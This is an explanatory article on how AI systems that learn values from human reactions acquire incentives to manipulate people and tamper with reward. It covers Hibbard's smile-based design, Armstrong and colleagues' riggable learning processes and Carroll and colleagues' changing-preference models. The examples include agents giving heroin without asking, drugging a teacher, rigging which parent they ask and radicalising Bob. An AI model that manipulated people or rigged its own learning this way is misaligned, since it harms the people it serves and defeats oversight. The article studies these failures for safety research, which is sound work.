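# How learning values from a person's reactions creates incentives to manipulate that person and tamper with reward

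## What it means to learn values from a person's reactions

Value learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a machine infers what a person wants from how they respond to it. Almost any response can serve as evidence, such as a rating, a correction, a choice between two options, an answer to a question or a smile. Much of the work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Ordinarily a programmer supplies the rule that computes the score, but in value learning the machine has to infer that rule from the person, in many designs while still acting around them.

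Designers have systems learn values from people's reactions because people are bad at writing goals down. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how a designer typically starts with a simple, plausible scoring rule, sees the system find an easy but unintended way to score well, adds a requirement to the rule, and repeats the process. The stakes rise with the power of the system. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a superintelligent machine told to eliminate cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Making the system more intelligent doesn't by itself solve this problem, because a system can understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote.

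A person can instead show the machine what to do, but only if they can do the task in a form the machine can copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Nobody can demonstrate how such a robot should move, but most people can recognise when it moves well.

### The loop and its parts

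In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Its reward is the score it receives. Because the agent can rarely be sure what an action will lead to, it tries to maximize expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected reward of 5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 4.

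Learning from reactions adds a reward model, a learned function that predicts how well a person would rate an outcome. Training runs in a loop. The agent acts, the person reacts, and the training process treats the reaction as evidence and adjusts the reward model to fit it. The policy then moves towards whatever the adjusted model scores highly, and the person reacts to the agent's new actions.

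The intended reward is the score that would reflect what the person actually wants done, while the implemented reward is the score that the agent trains on or acts to raise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this distinction because the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent receives the correct reward. For example, if engineers want to reward helpfulness and fit a reward model to thumbs-up clicks, the implemented reward is for whatever earns clicks, though it may agree with the intended reward for a long time.

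### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal to build a machine's values out of human reactions. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would find loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so that they would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". Hibbard saw some of the danger in this and warned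 against relying only on average happiness, which might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) quotes this message in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* and replies that an intelligent mind would build a rich model of human happiness that included family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that his own model of the world had never led him to think of replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording. In a later draft, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006) added that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would certainly not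 mistake a tiny picture for a smile.

Part of this dispute is about recognition. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that any finite set of labelled photographs is compatible with a huge number of concepts. A few smiles marked "yes" and a few frowns, cats and boats marked "no" do not determine how a molecular smiley face should be marked. People find the answer obvious only because they already know what they want the machine to do.

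But the essay also argues that Hibbard's proposal fails even with a perfect recogniser. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the proposal appears to work. Once the machine is powerful enough, it can fix a human face into a permanent smile and mass-produce copies. Hibbard's point about accuracy partly answers the example of the pictures, but not this one, because the human faces really are smiling. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same worry about reinforcement learning in general. A simple agent may associate high reward with satisfying people, while a smarter one may find that it can get the reward without doing so.

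In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded that "the AI will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans", turning them into people it can satisfy more easily. He still held that Yudkowsky's smiley-face claim was mistaken, and called it moot. He also credited an earlier warning by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In 2005, Hutter had discussed the possibility that any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans might manipulate or threaten them to increase it.

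*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out a revised design that splits the work between two agents. The first learns a model of the world, including a model of each person's values, and takes no actions in the world while it learns. Separate, human-level systems talk to people. The second agent then takes over and acts. It judges a possible future by presenting it to the modelled people *as they were before it began to act* and asking them for a value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore can't raise the score by changing people, as it could in the naive version, where the people living in that future do the scoring.

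Hibbard pointed out a drawback of this fix in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). People's values develop, and running the world forever on their old values would also be a catastrophe. He therefore had the agent relearn human values periodically. The agent always plans using values already on record, but later records describe people it has been acting among for some time, and its actions may have changed their values.

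### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* treated the problem more abstractly. A reinforcement learner maximises reward, Dewey argued, and may rearrange its environment to get more of it whether or not that serves any human goal. He proposed value learners instead. Such an agent carries a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible history of events according to how good that history is. It also has a probability for each candidate, which depends on the history so far. The agent scores a possible history h by the sum, over all candidates u, of

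P(u | h) × u(h)

and picks the action with the highest expected score.

*value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich either to your workplace or to your home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to your wanting it at work and 40 per cent to your wanting it at home, and that the right delivery scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Flying straight to work has an expected score of 0.6. If phoning you lowers the score by 0.1 but reveals where you want the sandwich, the drone scores 0.9 whichever answer it gets, so it calls without needing a programmed rule about asking questions.

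But the history h includes the drone's own actions as well as your answer, and the formula doesn't specify how the probabilities should depend on those actions. Hibbard's book notes that the whole sum is equivalent to one fixed utility function over histories, so the drone's incentives depend almost entirely on the mechanism that produces the probabilities. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, later established conditions under which some value-learning agents have a motive to choose which values they end up with.

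### Learning from comparisons

Hibbard and Dewey wrote about machines that nobody could build. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled up learning from human reactions so that it worked with the neural networks of the day. Each reaction was just a person's choice between two video clips.

Other researchers had tried comparisons before. Akrour and colleagues, in 2012 and 2014, asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, in small environments where they could describe the reward with hand-coded features. The 2017 system worked on Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and its clips lasted one to two seconds. Three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned to maximise the predicted reward; the system picked pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour and sent them to a person; and the reward model trained on all the choices collected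 so far. To get from choices to numbers, the researchers assumed that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A is the predicted reward added up over clip A, and R_B the same for clip B. If the totals are equal the formula gives 50 per cent. A lead of 1 for clip A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. Chess ratings work on a similar principle, with the gap between two players' ratings standing for one player's chance of beating the other. Since people slip, the researchers also built in a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random.

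Learning from comparisons took little human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of one person's time, and people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

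Chatbot developers now apply the same idea to text. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually combine this with other methods, such as training on problems with checkable solutions. Researchers also continue to vary the method. For example, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the predicted rewards in Christiano and colleagues' comparison formula with the policy's own probabilities.

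### Learning first, or learning while acting

Learning a reward and acting on it are usually separate stages. Engineers collect the judgements, fit a reward model to them, freeze it, and then let the agent optimise for it. In online learning, the agent pursues its current estimate of what the person wants while the person's reactions are still changing that estimate.

A frozen reward model has errors in it, and a policy under training tends to find them. If people keep judging new behaviour during training, they can mark down each exploit as it appears. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback online in this way improved performance and kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that when an agent learns its reward and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target of optimisation. An agent that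 can influence the person can influence what it will later receive reward for. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can shift its expected result, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Others describe the problem as feedback tampering.

An agent that shares a home or a long conversation with its judge has many more ways to affect that person than a program that plays Atari, which can affect the contractor who judges it almost only through the clips the contractor watches.

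Freezing the reward model before the agent acts removes only part of the problem. The agent cannot alter a record that was complete before it started, but its reward may still depend on live human reactions. Hibbard's 2001 machine learned first and acted later, with a hard-wired recogniser, and still had an incentive to produce smiles because live human expressions were the input to its reward. Everitt and colleagues treat the online case as the clearest one to model. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to offline training, but leave the details to later work.

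### A household assistant

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use an automated personal assistant as their standard example in *REALab*. In a household version of this example, the assistant cooks, cleans and orders the groceries. Each evening its owner scores the day out of ten, and overnight the assistant updates its estimate of what she likes and plans the next day accordingly. The intended reward is her satisfaction by the standards she held before the assistant had any effect on them, while the implemented reward is the number she enters.

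Suppose she has been giving sixes. The assistant can raise the score to an eight by serving her better, for example by learning that she dislikes onions and wants the kitchen clean before breakfast, and acting on it. It can also raise the score by changing how she reacts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an assistant might get its user dependent on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. An owner who spends her evenings on such a game may give an eight even though the kitchen is still dirty. The assistant receives the same number in both cases, and the overnight update reinforces whatever it did that day.

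## How a reaction turns from evidence into a target

The household assistant's overnight update treats the owner's score as evidence about what she likes, but the assistant's own behaviour helped produce that score. Armstrong and colleagues worked out mathematically when this gives an agent a reason to steer what it learns, and what the agent will then do. Their main example, a child asking a parent for career advice, is simple enough to calculate by hand.

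### What the agent maximises

At each of a fixed number of steps, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The complete sequence of actions and observations is its history, h. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. The agent starts with a learning process instead of a single reward function. This process is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the correct reward function, given the history h.

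The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value, where

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × [ Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h) ]

The symbol Σ means "add up over". The part in square brackets is Dewey's sum, with reward functions in place of utility functions. Each candidate's weight is the probability that the agent will have settled on it by the end of the history. The outer sum averages over histories, weighting each by its probability under the policy.

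Inside the brackets, R(h) measures how well things went according to R, and P(R | h) is the weight given to R. Both terms depend on the history, which the policy affects. The agent can therefore raise its value by doing better on a given reward function, or by making it more likely that it ends up with a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Both kinds of gain count equally in the formula. If a person's answer is part of the history and determines the weights, the agent has an incentive to control that answer.

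A small change in an agent's abilities can create this problem. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a forum post by Armstrong, gives the example of a bot that guards the secret parts of an online forum. (Wireheading means an agent seizing control of its own reward signal.) The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which is judged by whether they type the correct password. If the bot can send only one fixed message, asking for the password, the reply depends on what the user already knows. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them in.

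### Why the agent uses the goal it ends up with

The value formula scores a whole history by the reward function that the agent has learned by the end. Scoring the future by the agent's current estimate instead causes a different failure, which the forum post *cake or death* works through. An agent is unsure whether its programmer wants cake or death, and gives each a probability of one half. It can make one cake, worth 0.5 by its current estimate, or three deaths, worth 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it produces the deaths and scores 1.5. If it asks, it has to do what the programmer says, which is equally likely to score 0.5 or 1.5 by that same estimate. The average is 1, so the agent does better by not asking.

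Scoring by the final goal removes this problem. After hearing "cake", the agent will value the cake at 1, and after hearing "death" it will value the three deaths at 3. Asking is now worth 2 on average, so the agent asks. The sandwich drone from the previous section needs the same rule to gain anything from phoning. But the rule also makes one answer worth more to the agent than the other. If it can trick or bribe the programmer into saying "death", it is certain to score 3.

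In 2015, Armstrong traced the problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent learning new values already has values, and these affect how willing it is to learn and whether it will interfere with the learning. Under the 2020 formula, the agent no longer tries to preserve its current estimate, but it can still benefit from choosing what it learns next.

### The child who asks a parent

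A child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Each parent may say "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds. In this example, the rule for learning from an answer stays fixed while the child's prior, the probabilities the child gives the four worlds before asking, varies.

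Suppose first that the parents are known to agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, there is an even chance of each answer, and the expected reward is 5.5. The question reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is therefore uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues make that term precise by requiring some rule P(R | μ) that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible world μ, such that

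P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here, a world specifies how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent can learn from its actions which world it is in, but it can't change which world that is, so it can't change the correct reward function either.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, each with an even chance of saying "banker". The expected reward is again 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, and the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. This process is unriggable, which means that the agent's expected final reward function is the same under every policy, and remains so after every history. An average of reward functions is itself a reward function, so half banker and half doctor is a well-defined goal. The condition is a version of a rule in probability theory called conservation of expected evidence. If you can predict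 that your next observation will make you more confident of something, you should be more confident already.

Yet this second process is influenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that banking is correct. Since it can't rule out being in this world, banking must be the correct career here. But if it asks the father and hears "doctor", the same argument makes medicine the correct career in the same world. These conclusions contradict each other, so no rule of the form P(R | μ) can reproduce what the child learns. In the two worlds where the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides which career it learns is correct, so there is no correct career for it to discover.

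Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. This process is riggable, because the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother, even though it already knows her answer.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey guessed that an unriggable process would rule out an average effect of the agent's decision on its reward function, while an uninfluenceable one would rule out any effect in each individual case. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally shows the difference, because its average effect is zero but it affects every patient. The example of the independent parents fits Carey's guess. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's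 career in two of the four worlds, once in each direction.

### Exploiting a process with fixed odds

An agent can gain from an influenceable process even when it can't change the odds of each goal. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a chess game in which a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. Normally the agent's goal is for its own side to do well. The white goal gives a reward of 1 if white wins, and the black goal gives a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals, so that it will play white with the black goal or black with the white goal. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

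*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the correct reward function or set its reward function at random, with the same odds of each outcome. If the learning process accepts both methods as settling the question, the agent can toss a coin when the human is slow to answer. The coin toss doesn't bias the result, but the agent no longer learns what the human wants. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, and the infant answers at random. Both answers are equally likely whichever person the robot asks, so it has no reason to prefer the adult's answer.

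This balance is also fragile. In the parents example, it depends on the child giving equal probability to the two worlds in which the parents disagree. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes what happens if the agent, now a robot, finds one parent's diary before asking. Suppose the diary raises to 90 per cent the probability that the mother will say "banker", while the probability that the father will say it stays at 50 per cent. The robot can now make banking more likely by asking her, so the process has become riggable. This happened without any change to the learning rule, because the robot learned something true about its parents, as a capable robot would be expected to do.

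Despite this difference, the two properties are almost equivalent. The paper's Theorem 4 shows that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history. The value formula depends only on that average, so the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

The proof assigns each world a goal that makes the sums come out right. In the parents example, the child starts with half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds half the banker reward and subtracts half the doctor reward, and hearing "doctor" does the reverse. The proof gives each world the starting average plus the shifts from both parents' answers, including the answer the child never hears. If both parents would say "banker", the goal for that world is one and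 a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If they would disagree, the shifts cancel and leave half of each.

Suppose the child asks the mother and she answers "banker". The father's answer is still unknown, but because the process is unriggable, the two possible shifts from his answer average to zero. The child's expected goal is therefore pure banker, as it was under the original rule. For longer histories, the proof builds the worlds and their goals one step at a time.

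*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a counterpart in which a ghost with its own opinion about the robot's career possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot sees the same answers with the same probabilities as it did with independent parents, but both answers now depend on the ghost's opinion. Extra information doesn't let the robot gain by choosing which parent to ask. If it finds the ghost's diary, for example, its expectations about both parents' answers change together.

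Equivalence to an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The chess agent's learning process is unriggable, so Theorem 4 applies to it too, and some uninfluenceable process would make an agent throw its games in the same way. The equivalent process is built from whatever worlds and goals the algebra requires to match the behaviour, so those worlds may be impossible and the goals may be ones nobody had in mind.

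### Accepting a sure loss

A riggable process can even lead the agent to choose an action that is bad by the standards of every goal it could learn. The child in the earlier example knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If asking the mother now reduces the reward by one point under either goal, the rewards are as follows.

| Goal used to score the child | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
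|---|---:|---:|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

In each row, asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother. But asking the mother also makes the child a banker, and asking the father makes it a doctor. The child therefore compares 9 with 1, which are in different rows, and asks the mother.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more concrete example. Designers arrange an agent's rewards so that asking a person before doing something always scores higher than doing it without asking. If the agent gives the person heroin without asking, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking first. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking first. Asking scores two points higher under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin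 without asking because it earns 5 that way and would earn only 1 by asking.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. Such an agent expects to learn the same goal on average, whatever it does. If one policy is certain to earn more reward than another under every candidate goal, it also earns more under any average of those goals, so the agent has no reason to choose the worse policy.

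Theorem 7 adds a converse. A learning process is riggable if and only if the optimal policy accepts a sure loss under some relabelling of the process's reward functions. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

To prove this, Armstrong and colleagues take the last point in a history at which two actions, say left and right, lead to different expected goals. They then change the rewards so that the goal expected after going left gives 1 for left and 2 for right, while the goal expected after going right gives −1 for left and 0 for right. They adjust all the other candidate goals in the same pattern, so that every goal gives one point more for right than for left, and any other action earns 0. The agent is scored by the goal that its action leads to, so it goes left, which earns it 1, rather than right,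 which earns it 0.

The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent will accept a sure loss with its current rewards. In the first version of the parents example, asking the mother carries no penalty, so no sure loss occurs. Adding a one-point penalty produces one. So a designer who tests a riggable process with one set of rewards and sees sensible behaviour has little assurance about what it will do with another.

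An agent may also act only to justify what it has already done. *Reward function learning* describes a household robot whose goal depends on the position of a lever, which the robot can move between cooking and washing. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas, walk to the lever, set it to cooking and stop. The walk produces no food and loses a little reward each turn, but setting the lever makes the earlier cooking count in full. The robot would have done better under either goal if it had stopped as soon as the pizzas were cooked.

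### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues put the parents example into a gridworld, a simulated environment made of squares, to see whether ordinary trial-and-error learning would arrive at these policies. The grid is four squares by three. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. The money is one square north and the stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. Until then, its goal is half banker and half doctor, and it can go straight to the money or the stethoscope without asking either parent.

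The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. They ran each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, regardless of what it actually did. They treated the mother's answer as the correct career, so both agents can be scored against it.

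| How the parents answer | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independently, with even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
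| In agreement, with even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the comparison agent goes directly to the money in one turn and scores 9.9. The standard agent takes five turns because it has to walk to the mother and back first. It gains no information from the visit, but under its learning rule the banker goal becomes certain only if the answer is part of its history. The visit is also a sure loss, since going straight north would have been better under either goal.

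When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. Until it asks, its goal remains half banker, so the money is worth half of 10, less 0.1 for the turn, or 4.9. Asking would make its goal entirely doctor and leave it with a score below 1. By the mother's standard, the agent has spent a turn and achieved nothing, for a score of −0.1, although it could have scored 0.9 by taking a single step south. Of the four results, this one has the widest gap between the agent's own score and what its behaviour is worth. Judged only by its own score, the agent would appear to do far better than the comparison agent.

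When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Visiting him and coming back to the money or the stethoscope takes three turns instead of five. The agent ends up with 9.7 or 0.7, which averages 5.2 by its own count. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard. Its true average is therefore 2.45. The odds of each career were the same with either parent, so the agent wasn't pushing its goal in any direction, but it still learned from the wrong person to save two turns. In the last set-up the parents agree, so the father is as good a source as the mother, and both agents learn the same policy.

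These experiments show that a simple learning method can find the odd policies the theory describes, but they aren't evidence about how often a realistic system would behave this way. The researchers wrote the learning rule by hand and included the agent's current belief about its goal in the 36 situations that Q-learning distinguishes. A chatbot or household robot doesn't have such a simple, explicit learning rule or belief about its goal.

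### What the results assume

The theory assumes that the agent knows how its actions, observations and learned goal depend on one another, including the relevant probabilities, and uses this to plan ahead. The child has to know in advance what each parent is likely to say and that the answer will determine its goal. Otherwise, it has no reason to choose one parent over the other. The gridworld agent needed less foresight because it repeated the same short episode many times and could learn by trial which visits led to more reward. An agent therefore needs this knowledge, but may get it from a model of the person or from long practice.

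The theory also assumes that the agent scores itself by the goal it ends up with. The commenter who proposed the heroin example asked whether the agent could instead choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result, which the commenter took to be how Christiano and colleagues' system worked. This would remove the comparison between 5 and 1. Armstrong replied that the current estimate itself depends on what the agent has done so far. The change also has a drawback, because an agent that ranks its future by its current estimate gains by not asking, as in *cake or death*.

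In May 2020, Armstrong had a related exchange with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, about assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* records Shah's argument that an optimal machine in such a game can't rig its learning, because the true reward function is fixed from the start and the machine maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs about that function. Shah thought that rigging arises when designers fix a rule for updating the estimate of the reward function and then train a separate planner against that rule. The planner can then learn things about the world that the rule doesn't take into account, and use them to manipulate the estimate.

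Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things beyond the machine's influence, but he objected that many designs only appear to meet this condition. For example, "Start at 50–50 between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" has a prior and an update rule, yet it is entirely riggable. Shah agreed that a bad prior or update rule could still lead to bad behaviour, and he did not claim that setting up an assistance game makes a machine safe, so the two disagreed less than it first appeared. The remaining practical question is whether anyone can specify the link between human behaviour and human preferences well enough for Shah's guarantee to apply.

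What people do shows what they want only under further assumptions, so the link between the two is hard to specify. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of someone who keeps returning to a restaurant, orders the Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends. This is good evidence that they like the dish, unless they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. A machine needs a rule for telling these cases apart, and it can't get that rule from the observations alone.

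*Reward function learning* notes that anything involving human feedback is generally influenceable and riggable, which includes systems that learn from live human reactions. It adds that a little rigging might be worth accepting in exchange for other good qualities. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem because people usually want to be able to correct a machine after they have switched it on, but designers have to settle a great deal in advance to make a process that nobody can rig.

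An uninfluenceable learning process can still be inaccurate. "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is "ask the infant". *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's forum summary of the paper, illustrates this with an AI that has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI asks a guard at random and treats the answer as true, it is learning properly in the formal sense, although the answer may be a lie. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest, and accept an answer only once it was certain whom it was asking. This version is riggable, because if the honest guard seems likely to say "cake" and death is easier to provide, the AI can stop its enquiries just short of certainty, or take control of the honest guard and make him say "death".

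In a long critical comment on the same post, a commenter argues that a learning process can be uninfluenceable in the mathematical sense and still give the agent a reason to manipulate the teacher. In the commenter's example, the process always arrives at the same reward function, which rewards the agent for how much the human teacher smiles over the whole history. No action can change that result, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. Hibbard's 2001 machine was in much the same position. The commenter thinks a useful safety property would have to treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, since the agent in this example gets its reward by changing the teacher.

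## Incentives to change what the person wants

In the parents example, the child chooses which parent to ask but can't change what either parent would say. An AI system that spends months with someone may be able to change their answers, because what people want shifts over time and depends partly on what they encounter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, although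 the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, by giving the person a changing cognitive state, written θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule for what happens next becomes

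P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the current state of the world, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ are the world and the person one step later. A single action can therefore change both the world and the standards by which the person will judge the next action.

Here, R_θ is the reward function that a good reward-learning method would produce if engineers ran it on the person in cognitive state θ. It can reflect tiredness, temptation and mistakes as well as settled values. The analysis assumes that the AI knows all these reward functions and how they change, so the problems below would remain even if it knew a person's current wants perfectly.

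A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest total reward when R_θ scores every step. If no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, the process is *normatively ambiguous*. The designer then has to decide whether to use the person's earlier standards, their later ones or some mixture.

To say that an AI influenced someone, you also need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with one of doing nothing. The AI influences the person if the two policies lead to different probabilities for the person's future cognitive states. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. The definition is deliberately broad and includes changes that are only side effects of pursuing something else.

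### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next step, which is his "influenced" state. Doing nothing puts him in his "natural" state. Bob starts in the natural state, and his rewards are as follows.

| Bob's state when he judges the action | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
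|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, so Bob's standards at each step determine the reward for that step. Doing nothing always earns 10. The first piece of conspiracy content earns −100 because Bob still has his original standards, but each later piece earns 100 because his standards have changed.

| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing the content |
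|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI leaves Bob alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans further ahead. Judging all ten steps, natural Bob would give the conspiracy content −1,000 and inaction 100, while influenced Bob would give the content 1,000 and inaction −1,000. The AI's total for the content is 800 because it counts natural Bob's opinion once and influenced Bob's nine times. In the terms of the previous section, this process is riggable because the AI's actions decide which Bob scores most of the steps.

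Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective. Their reward is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on what the user wants at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should object more strongly when the AI has more time to benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets natural Bob vote strategically. If he can raise his objection from 100 to 10,000 to block the change, influenced Bob can raise his own score to bring it about, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding the rewards also assumes that a point represents the same amount of value for both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

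Another example in the paper makes the objective look worse. A person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in another. They prefer inaction by five points in both states, but influence puts them in the state where both scores are higher, so the AI influences them at every step except the last. Over three steps it earns 45, compared with 15 for inaction. This closely resembles the sure loss that a riggable learner accepts, except that here the AI causes the loss by changing the person.

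### Locking in the person's first wants

One fix is to learn what the person wants at the start and score everything by those initial preferences. If Bob begins in his natural state, this works, and the AI never shows him conspiracy content.

If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his wants, however, it will always show him more of them. If he somehow returns to his natural state and wants it to stop, the AI will push him back to the influenced state, because his current wishes don't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his wants from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob in the influenced state, he will ask to stay there. Hibbard's periodic relearning has the same weakness.

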